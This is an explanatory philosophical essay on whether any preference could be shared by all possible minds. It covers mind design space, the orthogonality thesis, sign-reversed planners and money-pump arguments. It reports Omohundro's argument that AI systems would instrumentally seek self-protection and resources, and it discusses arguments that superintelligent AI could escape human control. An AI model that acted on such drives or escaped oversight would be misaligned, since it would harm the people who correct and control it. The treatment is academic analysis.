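# Whether the Preferences of All Possible Minds Can Be Characterised, and Why Preference Claims Are Usually Limited to a Peer Group

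## What a claim about all possible minds would say

A preference claim is a statement that someone ranks one outcome above another, and everyday speech often leaves open who that someone is. In "Everyone prefers ice cream to a beating", "everyone" might mean the people at the table, all living humans, all animals that eat, or every thinking thing that could ever exist. Few people would dispute the claim about the people at the table, but the claim about every thinking thing is much harder to assess, partly because it is unclear what would make it true.

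A preference claim's reference population is the set of minds the claim is about, whether or not the speaker names it. A peer group is a reference population that includes the speaker and whose members share an origin, a nature or a situation, such as humans or the citizens of one country. People who say "everyone" usually mean a peer group. Some philosophers, however, think reason alone would lead any agent to certain values, and that claim has to hold for minds quite unlike the speaker's.

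### Minds and the space that contains them

There is no agreed definition of a mind. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy acknowledges this and settles on "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment". A similar working definition is a system that represents its surroundings and selects actions. People and dogs qualify, some computer programs probably do, and rocks don't.

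Researchers disagree about where the boundary lies. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, a definition that includes single cells. One of their examples is the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*. When experimenters place food at the nodes of a network of channels, the mould settles into short, well-connected routes between them. Solé and colleagues model this as an electrical network that minimises the power it dissipates. They stress that the routes result from the mould's growth together with the channels people laid out, and that the mould does not compute the best route in any representational sense. On the working definition above, the mould probably has no preferences at all, though it might prefer short routes on a definition that requires only sensing and responding. Other researchers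 hold that cognition requires something specific, such as a nervous system or the manipulation of symbols, and warn that looser definitions would extend the word to any self-organising system.

Other writers define minds by experience or by outward traits. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and the median respondent put the probability that such systems are possible in principle at 90%. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the traits a system displays, and would include a system with stable goals, intelligence and autonomy even if it had no access to an external world. Such a system arguably does not meet the working definition, because it has no surroundings to represent.

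These disagreements affect any claim about all minds, because a broader definition of a mind admits more possible counterexamples. A narrow definition can make a claim true without telling us anything about minds. If the definition requires a mind to have goals, for example, then "every mind has goals" only repeats the definition. An informative claim about all minds would rule out something that the definition allows.

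The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could evolve or be built, whether or not they exist. The phrase comes from a 1984 paper by the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* that the space includes the animals on Earth, extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every artificial intelligence that anyone might build. Ball (2022) quotes the 1984 paper at some length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman started from familiar differences (between adults and infants, between cultures, between chimpanzees and mice, between identical computers running different programs) and denied that one major boundary separates things with minds from things without. In his view, there are many divisions, and "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He wanted researchers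 to classify minds by what they can and can't do, including internal processes such as recognising a face. He later added, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, that researchers should study the sets of requirements that different sorts of minds meet, which he called niches.

Yampolskiy lists several dimensions in Sloman's map that concern wanting: whether a mind can put off a goal or must follow it at once, how it handles competing goals, and whether it has motives about its own motives. Minds can therefore differ in how their wanting works as well as in what they want, and some may not have a stable ranking of outcomes that a claim about preferences could describe.

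Yampolskiy's own contribution is to treat minds as programs, which makes the space of minds a mathematical object. He assumes materialism and infers that software could accurately simulate any human or animal mind. Every mind then corresponds to a program, which is a string of binary digits and therefore a whole number. This makes the set of minds countable, meaning that they could all be placed in one numbered list. He also argues that the set is infinite, because copying a mind whose favourite number is N and changing that number to N+1 produces a new mind, and this can be repeated forever. Another way to produce endless new minds is to add a delay of one nanosecond after each of a mind's computational steps, then two nanoseconds, and so on.

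In principle, one could list all possible minds by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode a mind. But Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about how arbitrary programs behave, and whether a program is a mind is such a question. Yampolskiy proposes stopping each test after an arbitrary time limit, which lets the procedure continue but presumably misclassifies some of the slower minds.

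Yampolskiy's proofs establish that there are infinitely many possible minds, but very little about how varied they are. The delayed copies all want what the original wanted, and the minds with different favourite numbers could agree about everything else, including ice cream. Infinitely many minds could therefore all share a preference. Refuting the claim that they do requires variety of the right kind, which Yampolskiy asserts separately. He describes the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived as very similar in body and brain, and as a tiny subset of all possible minds. He also cites a map by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which humans fill a tiny circle, all biological life fills a slightly larger one around it, and minds in general take up the rest of a huge sheet.

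### Preferences and utility functions

An agent is anything that selects actions, and it has a preference when it ranks one outcome above another. The ranking gives the order of the outcomes but not how strongly the agent prefers one to the other, and that strength matters for many purposes.

A utility function supplies the missing information. It assigns a number to each outcome so that, when outcomes are uncertain, the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Suppose an agent assigns 10 to outcome A, 4 to B and 0 to C. A coin toss between A and C has an expected value of 5, so this agent would take the toss over a guaranteed B. A second agent that assigns 10, 6 and 0 would take B. The two agents choose differently even though both rank A above B and B above C.

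The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we multiply the first agent's numbers by 3 and add 100, they become 130, 112 and 100. The coin toss is now worth 115, which is still more than 112, and the agent's other choices stay the same too. In general, if $u$ describes an agent's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. So if one agent has a utility of 10 and another has a utility of 5, we can't conclude that the first cares twice as much, or even that it cares more.

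Preferences also differ in whether something is wanted for its own sake (a terminal preference) or as a means to something else (an instrumental preference). Someone may dislike a beating because it hurts (terminal) and also because broken fingers would keep her from finishing a sculpture (instrumental). An instrumental preference depends on beliefs as well as on further aims. If she came to believe that the beating would help her finish the sculpture, her instrumental preference would reverse, but she would still dislike the pain.

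A claim about all minds may hold for one kind of preference, terminal or instrumental, and fail for the other. "Every mind wants resources" could mean that every mind values resources in themselves, which is a terminal preference, or that every mind would find them useful for whatever else it values, which is an instrumental one. Evidence for the instrumental reading is not evidence for the terminal one. Yampolskiy cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued from economic theory that intelligent machines will want to improve themselves, acquire resources and protect themselves. These are naturally read as instrumental preferences. Yampolskiy also thinks a system could be built with no terminal goals, which would not be very motivated to do anything.

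### Four kinds of statement, and a small example

Much of the confusion about what "minds" prefer comes from conflating four kinds of statement that each need different support.

Suppose there are only three outcomes, A, B and C, and every mind ranks them without ties. The six possible rankings, with the best outcome first, are ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Suppose also that each ranking belongs to some possible mind.

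The example is simplified. Allowing ties would raise the number of rankings to thirteen, and ten outcomes would allow 3,628,800 strict rankings. The example also stipulates that at least one mind holds each ranking, which is contested for real outcomes. Yampolskiy reports a common assumption that highly intelligent minds will converge on one goal, and contrasts it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the thesis that a system can have any combination of intelligence and goals.

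A universal claim states that every member of a set has some property, so one counterexample refutes it. "All minds prefer A to B" is universal, and it is false in the example because a mind with the ranking BAC prefers B. Outside the example, a mind that is indifferent between A and B, or that has never ranked them, would also refute it. Neither would refute the weaker claim "No mind prefers B to A". Some universal claims are true in the example. Every mind has a favourite among the three outcomes, for instance, but that follows from the stipulation that all rankings are strict, and it does not show what any mind's favourite is.

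An existential claim states that at least one member of the set has the property, so one example proves it. "Some mind prefers A to B" is true here, since a mind with the ranking ABC does. An existential claim about real minds can be just as easy to prove, provided that the example is a possible mind and not only a verbal description.

According to Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least $2^{1,000,000,000}$ distinct designs, a number with about 301 million digits. Each design is a possible counterexample to the claim that every design has some property, and a possible example for the claim that at least one does. Whether any design is an actual counterexample depends on the property, and none is if the definition of a mind guarantees the property.

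Arbital adds that one may still think about properties that most mind designs have. Claims about most minds are statistical, and they are common in the literature, such as in "Most Minds are Irrational", a 2024 essay indexed on the *Mind Space* topic page of the discussion forum LessWrong. Assessing such a claim requires a measure, a rule that gives each mind or each set of minds a weight. In the example of the six rankings, three (ABC, ACB and CAB) put A above B, but the example does not specify how many minds hold each ranking, so one cannot yet judge whether most minds prefer A to B. If ABC and ACB have a weight of 0.3 each and the other four have 0.1 each, 70% of minds prefer A to B. If the two larger weights go to BAC and BCA instead, 30% do.

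The same difficulty is worse for real minds. Yampolskiy holds that a single new fact is enough to make a different mind, and that a drunk or starving person is temporarily a different mind from the same person sober and fed. Counted this way, one human life adds a long series of minds to the total. This makes no difference to claims about "all" or "some" minds, but it could completely change claims about "most". A survey of existing minds would not settle the matter either. Solé and colleagues find that known cognitive systems sit in clusters with large empty regions between them. For the simplest systems, those without neurons, they take the empty regions to be mostly forms that neither evolution nor engineers have yet produced, so existing minds are a poor sample of possible ones. Their map of these simple systems shows relative positions but not distances, so it cannot be used to work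 out how much of the space a region fills. Yampolskiy left the distribution of minds as a problem for future research.

An aggregate claim is about one ranking computed from the preferences of many minds. "Minds on the whole prefer A to B" sounds close to the statistical claim, but besides a measure of how much each mind counts, it needs a rule for combining their preferences and, if the rule adds up utilities, a common scale. For example, suppose two of three equally weighted minds assign 1 to A and 0 to B, while the third assigns 0 to A and 5 to B. Most of them prefer A, but B has the higher total, 5 to 2. Because the unit of the third mind's utilities is arbitrary, dividing its numbers by five changes none of its preferences, but it gives A the higher total, 2 to 1.

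A true universal claim would remove the need to choose weights or a rule for combining preferences. If every mind preferred A to B, then most minds would on any measure, and any sensible rule would rank A above B. Without a universal claim, any claim about most minds or about minds on the whole needs weights, and a claim about minds on the whole also needs a rule for combining preferences and often a scale.

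## The argument that no preference is shared by every possible mind

The best-known argument against universal claims about minds comes from two short essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on consecutive days in June 2008. In the first, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he argues that there is no single answer to what artificial intelligences will be like. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, but two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

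Yudkowsky supports the petunia comparison with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that animals, plants and bacteria all have in essentially the same form. Phil Goetz, who commented on the essay, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought this was a bad reason to believe it. He argued that every English document contains the word "the", and that this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a foreign play. Goetz seems right, because we can't infer how similar two minds' preferences are from how many parts they share. So the case has to rest on Yudkowsky's other argument, which is about numbers.

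### The trillion-bit argument

Yudkowsky considers only minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits or less, about 125 gigabytes. There are $2^{1,000,000,000,000}$ strings of exactly a trillion bits, a number with roughly 301 billion digits. As in Arbital's later version with a billion yes-or-no choices, each design is a possible exception to a claim about all of them. Yudkowsky says that the claim that every mind in this set does something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while the claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. He concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do, since the second is also a universal claim.

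He suspects people make such claims anyway because they put themselves in the mind's place and ask what they would do. Or they imagine a mind doing something, think of reasons they wouldn't do it, and infer that no such mind could exist.

The number of possible designs would be decisive if each design were an independent draw. Even if each had only one chance in $10^{100}$ of being an exception to some claim, the expected number of exceptions would have about 301 billion digits, and the claim would almost certainly be false.

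But the designs aren't independent draws. Whether a program has some property follows from its code, and sometimes logic determines the answer for every program at once. A commenter on the essay gave the example of the halting problem: no program, of a trillion bits or any other length, can correctly predict for every program whether it will eventually stop. This universal claim is true even though it has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and the claim that some program can make all these predictions is false despite having as many chances to be true. Another commenter, writing under Yudkowsky's second essay, similarly argued that one can't refute "every number from one to a trillion is positive" by pointing out how many numbers there are.

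The first of these commenters thought the counting works when a property corresponds to one particular bit of the specification. Half of all trillion-bit strings have a 1 in the seventeenth place, so the claim that all of them do fails. Preferences are rarely like that, because they usually depend on how many parts of a program work together, and flipping bits at random will often produce something that isn't a mind. Many of the strings are also duplicates for this purpose and, like Yampolskiy's delayed copies, add to the count without adding variety. If a billion bits are enough for some mind, a programmer could fill the remaining 999 billion with anything the program never reads, which gives $2^{999,000,000,000}$ strings with identical preferences.

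Yudkowsky's own summary is more careful than the count. He writes that somewhere in the space there is a mind with almost any *logically consistent* property. This excludes a mind that solves the halting problem. It also means that a critic of a universal claim needs an exception that is consistent with being a mind. The direct way to show that one exists is to describe it, and the count adds nothing once someone has done so.

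### Why the right argument would not persuade every mind

In the second essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky claims that for any argument, there is a physically possible mind that doesn't accept it. He therefore denies that minds that want different things now would all agree after hearing the right argument.

In "No Universally Compelling Arguments", Eliezer Yudkowsky reasons that a mind is a physical system, so its assent has to be a physical event. He imagines a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. We could build a nearly identical system in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under that transistor and sets the output to −3 volts instead. The argument doesn't persuade this second mind, because nothing in the system stops the grey man. Whether an argument compels assent therefore depends on the mind that processes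 it.

One commenter doubted that the altered system is a single mind. He imagined an upload of himself attached to a device that resets him whenever someone asks whether the sky is blue. He would call the upload a mind and the device external to it. One could likewise treat the grey man as an outsider who interferes with a mind that has been persuaded.

Yudkowsky gives a better example, which needs no saboteur. Two minds watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. The first applies Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of each colour, and puts the probability that the next ball is red at $(4+1)/(5+2) = 5/7$. The second follows Bayes's rule just as strictly but started with different assumptions about the barrel, and arrives at 2/7. The second mind may be less reasonable, but it made no error in updating. Yudkowsky thinks we can't avoid such disagreements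 by looking for a mind that starts with no assumptions, because a mind without any assumptions could reason no better than a rock.

This example is about beliefs, but at least the same difficulty applies to arguments about what to want. Such an argument can only persuade a mind that already cares about something the argument appeals to, or that is otherwise disposed to change its preferences on hearing it. Nothing guarantees that every mind meets either condition.

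### A planner with its preferences reversed

A more direct construction deals with preferences themselves, starting from a competent planner. The planner has a world model that predicts what each plan would lead to, a search procedure that generates plans to compare, and a utility function that scores the predicted outcomes. It carries out the plan with the highest expected score. The construction then reverses the sign of the utility function, so that $u$ becomes $-u$, and leaves the search procedure and world model unchanged.

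Suppose the original planner assigns 10 to A, 4 to B and 0 to C, like the earlier agent that took a coin toss between A and C over a guaranteed B. The reversed planner assigns −10, −4 and 0, so it ranks C first and A last. It values the toss at −5 and B at −4, so it takes B. The expected value of $-u$ is always minus the expected value of $u$, so whenever one planner strictly prefers one option to another, the other planner has the opposite preference.

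So if both planners are possible minds, they are enough to refute every claim of the form "All minds prefer X to Y". The reversed planner predicts as accurately and searches as thoroughly as the original, so it is hard to dismiss as stupid or confused.

Reversing the sign of a utility function preserves ties, so it can't refute the claim that all minds are *indifferent* between X and Y. We can refute that claim with a utility function that assigns, for example, 1 to X and 0 to Y.

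The construction is a weaker argument against shared instrumental preferences. Suppose the planner controls a robot with an empty battery. If the robot doesn't charge, it stays where it is and B happens. If it charges, it can bring about either A or C. The original planner charges to reach A and the reversed planner charges to reach C, so they make the same first move despite having opposite preferences. It could therefore still be true that all minds find some means useful, even though reversing preferences refutes every claim about what they all ultimately want.

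The construction is also easiest for a planner with separate components. A human brain or a trained neural network may have no single number whose sign anyone could flip, and even in a modular program the search might rely on shortcuts that work only for the original goal. But one mind that can be reversed, or that somebody designed with the opposite goal from the start, is enough to refute a universal claim, so the argument doesn't depend on being able to reverse every mind.

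A reversed planner that wants to be destroyed is a harder case, because it might succeed within minutes. It would still have been a mind with that preference while it existed, unless the definition of a mind requires it to last.

### The orthogonality thesis

The reversed planner is one instance of the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that agents at more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, or terminal preference. One of his examples is an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

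The words "more or less" are needed because a very simple agent can't have a goal that is too complicated for it to represent, and an agent whose goal is to be stupid is unlikely to stay intelligent. There is also a mathematical limit. If there are infinitely many possible states of the world and any ranking of them counts as a goal, there are uncountably many goals but only countably many programs, so most goals have no program that could express them. Even with these limits, a single possible mind with a contrary goal is enough to show that a preference isn't universal.

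Versions of the thesis differ a lot in strength. The weakest is that such combinations are logically possible. This is not quite enough here, because the space of possible minds contains only minds that could evolve or be built. Stuart Armstrong defends a stronger version in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical constructions and as physically possible agents. His theoretical example is AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. He also argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence humans could build directly or indirectly. He concludes that we can't presume an agent is moral because it is highly intelligent, and have to find out its goals directly.

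Someone who denies even the claim about physical possibility must hold that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue, although efficient algorithms can pursue its opposite. That might be true of a few strange goals, but it is hard to see why it would be true of ordinary ones.

None of these versions implies that all goals are equally easy to build into a machine. In the discussion under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, one commenter guessed that a paperclip maximiser would be harder to make than an AI with human values, because the machine would need a stable concept of a paperclip. Others answered that it could copy a shape or a large sample of manufactured clips. They disagreed about difficulty, but a mind that is difficult to build is still a possible mind. Nor does the thesis imply that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated among the minds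 people actually create. That much stronger claim would need evidence about how those minds come into existence.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how others use the thesis to argue that AI threatens human survival. A standard version of that argument has two premises: AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. An agent with general intelligence could presumably also consider whether its ends are good. Müller and Cannon tentatively conclude that using either notion of intelligence in both premises doesn't repair the argument.

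This objection may weaken the argument about human survival, but it leaves the case against universal preferences mostly intact. An agent with only instrumental intelligence represents its surroundings and selects actions, so it is a mind under the working definition, and its goals can be nearly anything. The objection matters more for claims about minds that reflect on their goals, but such minds need a standard by which to judge those goals. If the reversed planner considers switching back to $u$, it will predict a future in which it pursues $u$ and score that future by $-u$, so the score will usually be low. Müller and Cannon's objection would need agents that judge their goals by some other standard, and a reason to think this standard leads them all to the same goals.

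### Whether "every mind" was ever meant to include every program

Several readers thought Yudkowsky was attacking a view that nobody holds. One commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* pointed out that we meet irrational people every day, so no serious philosopher believes that an argument could convince every mind. The view worth discussing is that some arguments would convince any *sufficiently rational* mind. Another reader replied that few people explicitly claim more than this, but most present their arguments as though everyone should accept them.

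The critics are right that refuting the broader claim doesn't refute the narrower one, which is closer to what Kant and his followers defend. But the narrower claim depends on what "rational" means. If it means forming accurate beliefs and choosing effective means, the reversed planner is as rational as the original but has the opposite preferences. If it means being willing to adopt good values after hearing a good argument, the claim that all rational minds would adopt them is close to true by definition. The critics need a definition of rationality that excludes the reversed planner without assuming the values they hope to derive.

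In a 2013 LessWrong post, Chris Hallquist accepts that no moral argument would convince every possible mind, but replies that no argument in mathematics or science would either. One of his examples, which comes from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, is a mind that rejects modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A then B" and A. Adding a premise that the rule is valid wouldn't help, because the mind would still have to apply the rule to reach the conclusion. Another example is a mind that expects the future to be unlike the past, and so treats a method's past failures as a reason to keep using it.

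Hallquist also describes minds that can't learn. Suppose a mind is certain that a monkey filled an urn by choosing each ball independently, with a probability of 1/4 for red. After seeing three red balls drawn in a row, it still puts the probability that the next one is red at 1/4. Given what it assumes about the monkey, this is correct. A mind that approached every subject this way would never learn from experience.

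Hallquist argues that the existence of minds that no moral argument can persuade doesn't show that there is no objective truth about morality. Some possible minds would go on believing that the Earth is a few thousand years old whatever evidence they saw, and we don't conclude from this that there is no fact about the Earth's age.

This seems correct, but it supports a different kind of claim from the one at issue. A mind that denies that the Earth is billions of years old is mistaken, because that claim is about the Earth. But "every mind prefers X" is a claim about minds, so a mind that doesn't prefer X would make it false even if X were objectively better.

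Setting aside incompetent minds narrows the range of beliefs about mathematics and science far more than it narrows the range of terminal preferences. A mind that rejects modus ponens everywhere or never learns will make bad predictions, and its plans will tend to fail. One that wants to live but concludes that it should drink a poison it knows is deadly will soon die. If we consider only minds that do well in a complicated world, we can expect a good deal of agreement about how that world works, though a mind could do well and still be immovable on some question where its error does it little harm. The reversed planner also remains in this group, because its predictions are as good as anyone's.

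### Saving a universal claim by definition

The other common complaint about Yudkowsky's essays is that he never defines a mind, and some commenters asked him directly what he meant by the word. Goetz, agreeing with another reader, thought Yudkowsky used it for something like any computable function, when it ought to mean a control program that an agent uses to accomplish goals in the real world. Where they apply, Goetz would add the restrictions that the mind looks after itself, competes with others for resources, or belongs to an evolving society of minds. He speculated that sufficiently intelligent AIs meeting all these conditions might vary less than humans do. He gave no argument that the variation shrinks this far, but it is reasonable to think the conditions reduce it, since a planner that wants to be destroyed would be unlikely to survive the competition.

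Yudkowsky had anticipated a cruder version of this argument, having seen people say that anything which behaves differently is "by definition" not a mind. That definition would protect any claim about all minds from counterexamples, even the claim that they all prefer ice cream to a beating, but only by making the claim uninformative.

Manheim (2024), in *Most Minds are Irrational*, shows how much can depend on such choices. He imagines an agent that compares items two at a time, with no rule requiring the comparisons to be consistent. Three items make three pairs and therefore eight possible patterns of preference. Six of these are rankings, and the other two are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In general, $k$ items allow $2^{k(k-1)/2}$ patterns, of which only $k!$ are rankings. The proportion of rankings is 75% with three items, 37.5% with four, 2.2% with six and about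 one in ten million with ten. Manheim counts agents with cycles as irrational because a trader could drain their money by repeatedly charging them to swap an item for one they prefer.

An agent whose preferences among three items form a cycle has no favourite. "Every mind has a favourite" was true of the six rankings, but it is false once we allow Manheim's patterns. Manheim notes that if he had allowed only rankings, all of his agents would have been rational by definition.

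He makes a similar point about chess. Almost any arbitrarily chosen chess program would lose to a perfect opponent. But if we look at what a program does and then call the result its goal, nearly all of these programs achieve their goals, however clumsily. One could then say that every program prefers whatever it ends up doing. That claim about preferences would be universal, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what a program will do next.

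### Claims that include a condition

The reversed planner refutes any claim that all minds prefer one particular outcome to another. It counts against a claim of the form "Every mind that has property P prefers X" only if the planner has P, so such claims have to be judged one at a time.

The claim that every mind with property P prefers X is true but useless if P already includes preferring X, as in "Every mind that loves ice cream prefers ice cream to nothing." A better claim names a property that we could check without first knowing whether the mind prefers X. In the robot example, both planners can foresee that an empty battery leaves them with B, and each knows that charging would let it reach something it prefers to B. Any planner that meets these conditions and loses nothing by charging has a reason to charge, whatever its goal is.

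The property can also be a shared origin. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might compel any neurologically intact human, and some preferences could likewise be shared by all such humans. Human brains resemble one another for reasons that have nothing to do with logic, so such a claim can be true of humans but provide very little evidence about other minds.

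## What follows from being an agent with goals

The two planners with the empty battery had opposite goals but made the same first move, because each could foresee that charging would help. Having goals and acting on them is therefore a natural condition to place on a claim about preferences, and it excludes very few minds. Having goals might require an agent to have consistent preferences, to resemble us closely enough for us to work out what it wants, or to want whatever is useful for nearly every goal.

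### Consistent preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved which patterns of preference a utility function can describe. Their theorem is about lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. An agent's preferences among lotteries follow the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

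- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance *p* of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

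Continuity lets us derive the numbers from the agent's preferences. The agent that assigned 10 to A, 4 to B and 0 to C prefers a 50% chance of A (and otherwise C) to a guaranteed B, and prefers B to a 30% chance of A. It is indifferent at 40%, so once we set A at 10 and C at 0, B must be 4.

None of the axioms refers to what the outcomes are. The theorem also holds in both directions, so any assignment of numbers to outcomes gives preferences that satisfy all four. The planner that maximises $u$ and the reversed planner that maximises $-u$ both satisfy them. The axioms exclude certain patterns of preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

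The usual argument against cyclic preferences, which Manheim gave, is that a trader could drain the agent's money. Gustafsson (2022) opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a story about an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because the better title is worth slightly less pay to her, but she prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. Each swap gets her a contract she prefers to the one she had, but she ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

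This only works if she doesn't foresee the later trades. Suppose she knows there will be exactly three offers. She can predict that once she holds B she will pay to get A back, so accepting the second trade would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She would rather have C and be $20 poorer, so she will refuse the second trade. Knowing this, she pays $20 for C and keeps it, which leaves her with a contract she prefers to the one she had.

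Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean now starts by asking for $20 to let her keep A with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her B for free, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C for free. By refusing all three offers, she would keep A and pay nothing. But she would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A for $20 and B for free. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays for a contract she already had. A longer series of offers can push the price above $1,000,000, provided that small additions of money don't change her preferences.

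The pump depends only on the preferences being cyclic, so it would work equally well on an agent with cyclic preferences about paperclips, and it wouldn't work on an agent that consistently prefers beatings to ice cream. It also doesn't show that minds with cyclic preferences are impossible, since a mind could have such preferences for its whole existence and never meet anyone who exploits them. Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational, and he says it doesn't matter whether anyone is likely to face the dean's offers.

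Even a constraint on the form of preferences needs some judgement about their content. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle only if staying at home is the same outcome in both comparisons. It may not be, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when the alternative is Rome. If an agent could divide outcomes like this without limit, any sequence of choices would count as consistent. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This is a claim about what a rational agent may care about, and the money pump argument cannot exclude any preferences without it.

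### Agents that can't compare some options

An agent that faces a choice has to do something, but its preferences can still violate Completeness. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album when you have no preference either way. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. But you might still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates Completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

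There is a money pump for gaps too. Someone who owns the egg swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley answers that she can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. He argues that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy protects her against every pump of this kind and never makes her act against a preference.

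Gustafsson agrees that nothing forces her to lose the dollar. He would still reject Thornley's policy, because he assumes that the rational choice depends only on the options still available. She refuses the second swap because she could have kept both the egg and the dollar, but that option is gone by then. He also argues that agents who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan face other problems. This disagreement matters much more for what rationality requires than for which minds are possible, because a programmer could give an agent preferential gaps and a memory of what it has turned down.

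Thornley mainly argued against a common claim in the AI literature that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent will throw away something it values unless its choices maximise expected utility. He checked the theorems cited for this claim and found that none states it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and the complete class theorem, which is about policies that do worse than an alternative, assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume Completeness.

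A critic commenting on Thornley's post replied with a short theorem. Suppose that for every pair of possible worlds, an agent has a price it would pay to switch from one to the other. If nobody can drain its money through a series of switches, it can't have a cycle of three worlds in which it would pay for two of the switches and make the third for free. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out cycles and doesn't establish that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic had already noted that assuming a price for every pair presupposes Completeness. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. The critic also thought that these theorems can't show that an AI will have goals, so expecting it to have them requires a separate argument.

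Within a single series of choices, an agent with gaps in its preferences and a good memory may look as though it had a complete ranking all along. But in a new series it may settle the same gap the other way, which an agent with a fixed strict preference wouldn't do. Even if the consistency arguments succeeded completely, they would show only that agents maximise the expected value of some utility function, and the reversed planner already does that.

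### Preferences that someone else could recognise

A consistent agent could want anything, but perhaps we could identify its preferences only if they fell within certain limits. In "Judging Interpersonal Interests" (1986), the philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can ascribe preferences only to a creature we find largely like ourselves. The problem is that actions depend on both beliefs and preferences. A man who walks past a bakery might dislike bread, or he might think the bakery is closed. We can't tell what he wants without knowing what he believes, or the reverse. An interpreter gets started by assuming that he mostly believes what she would believe in his place, and that he mostly wants things she can see some point in wanting.

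If we need this likeness only to *detect* preferences, there could be minds with preferences so strange that we would never recognise them, and these minds would still be counterexamples to universal claims. The more ambitious view is that a creature has preferences only if someone could interpret it in this way. Every creature with preferences would then have to be largely like its interpreter.

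Requiring that minds be interpretable still wouldn't give us a single preference that all of them share. Suppose an interpreter prefers warmth to cold, company to solitude, and ice cream to a beating, and can make sense of any creature that agrees with her on at least two of these. She could then interpret three creatures that each disagree with her about a different one, but none of the three preferences would be common to all of them. The reversed planner might even be interpretable without sharing any of her preferences, since it has the same beliefs as the original planner and reasons about plans in the same way. Whether that is enough depends on how much agreement about values the interpreter needs.

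*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who wants to learn a person's preferences from her behaviour. To make this as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the observer already knows her policy, $\pi$, which is exactly what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to split the policy into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all her biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

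Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. The proof uses the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. So without assumptions about how rational a person is, their behaviour doesn't rule out any preferences.

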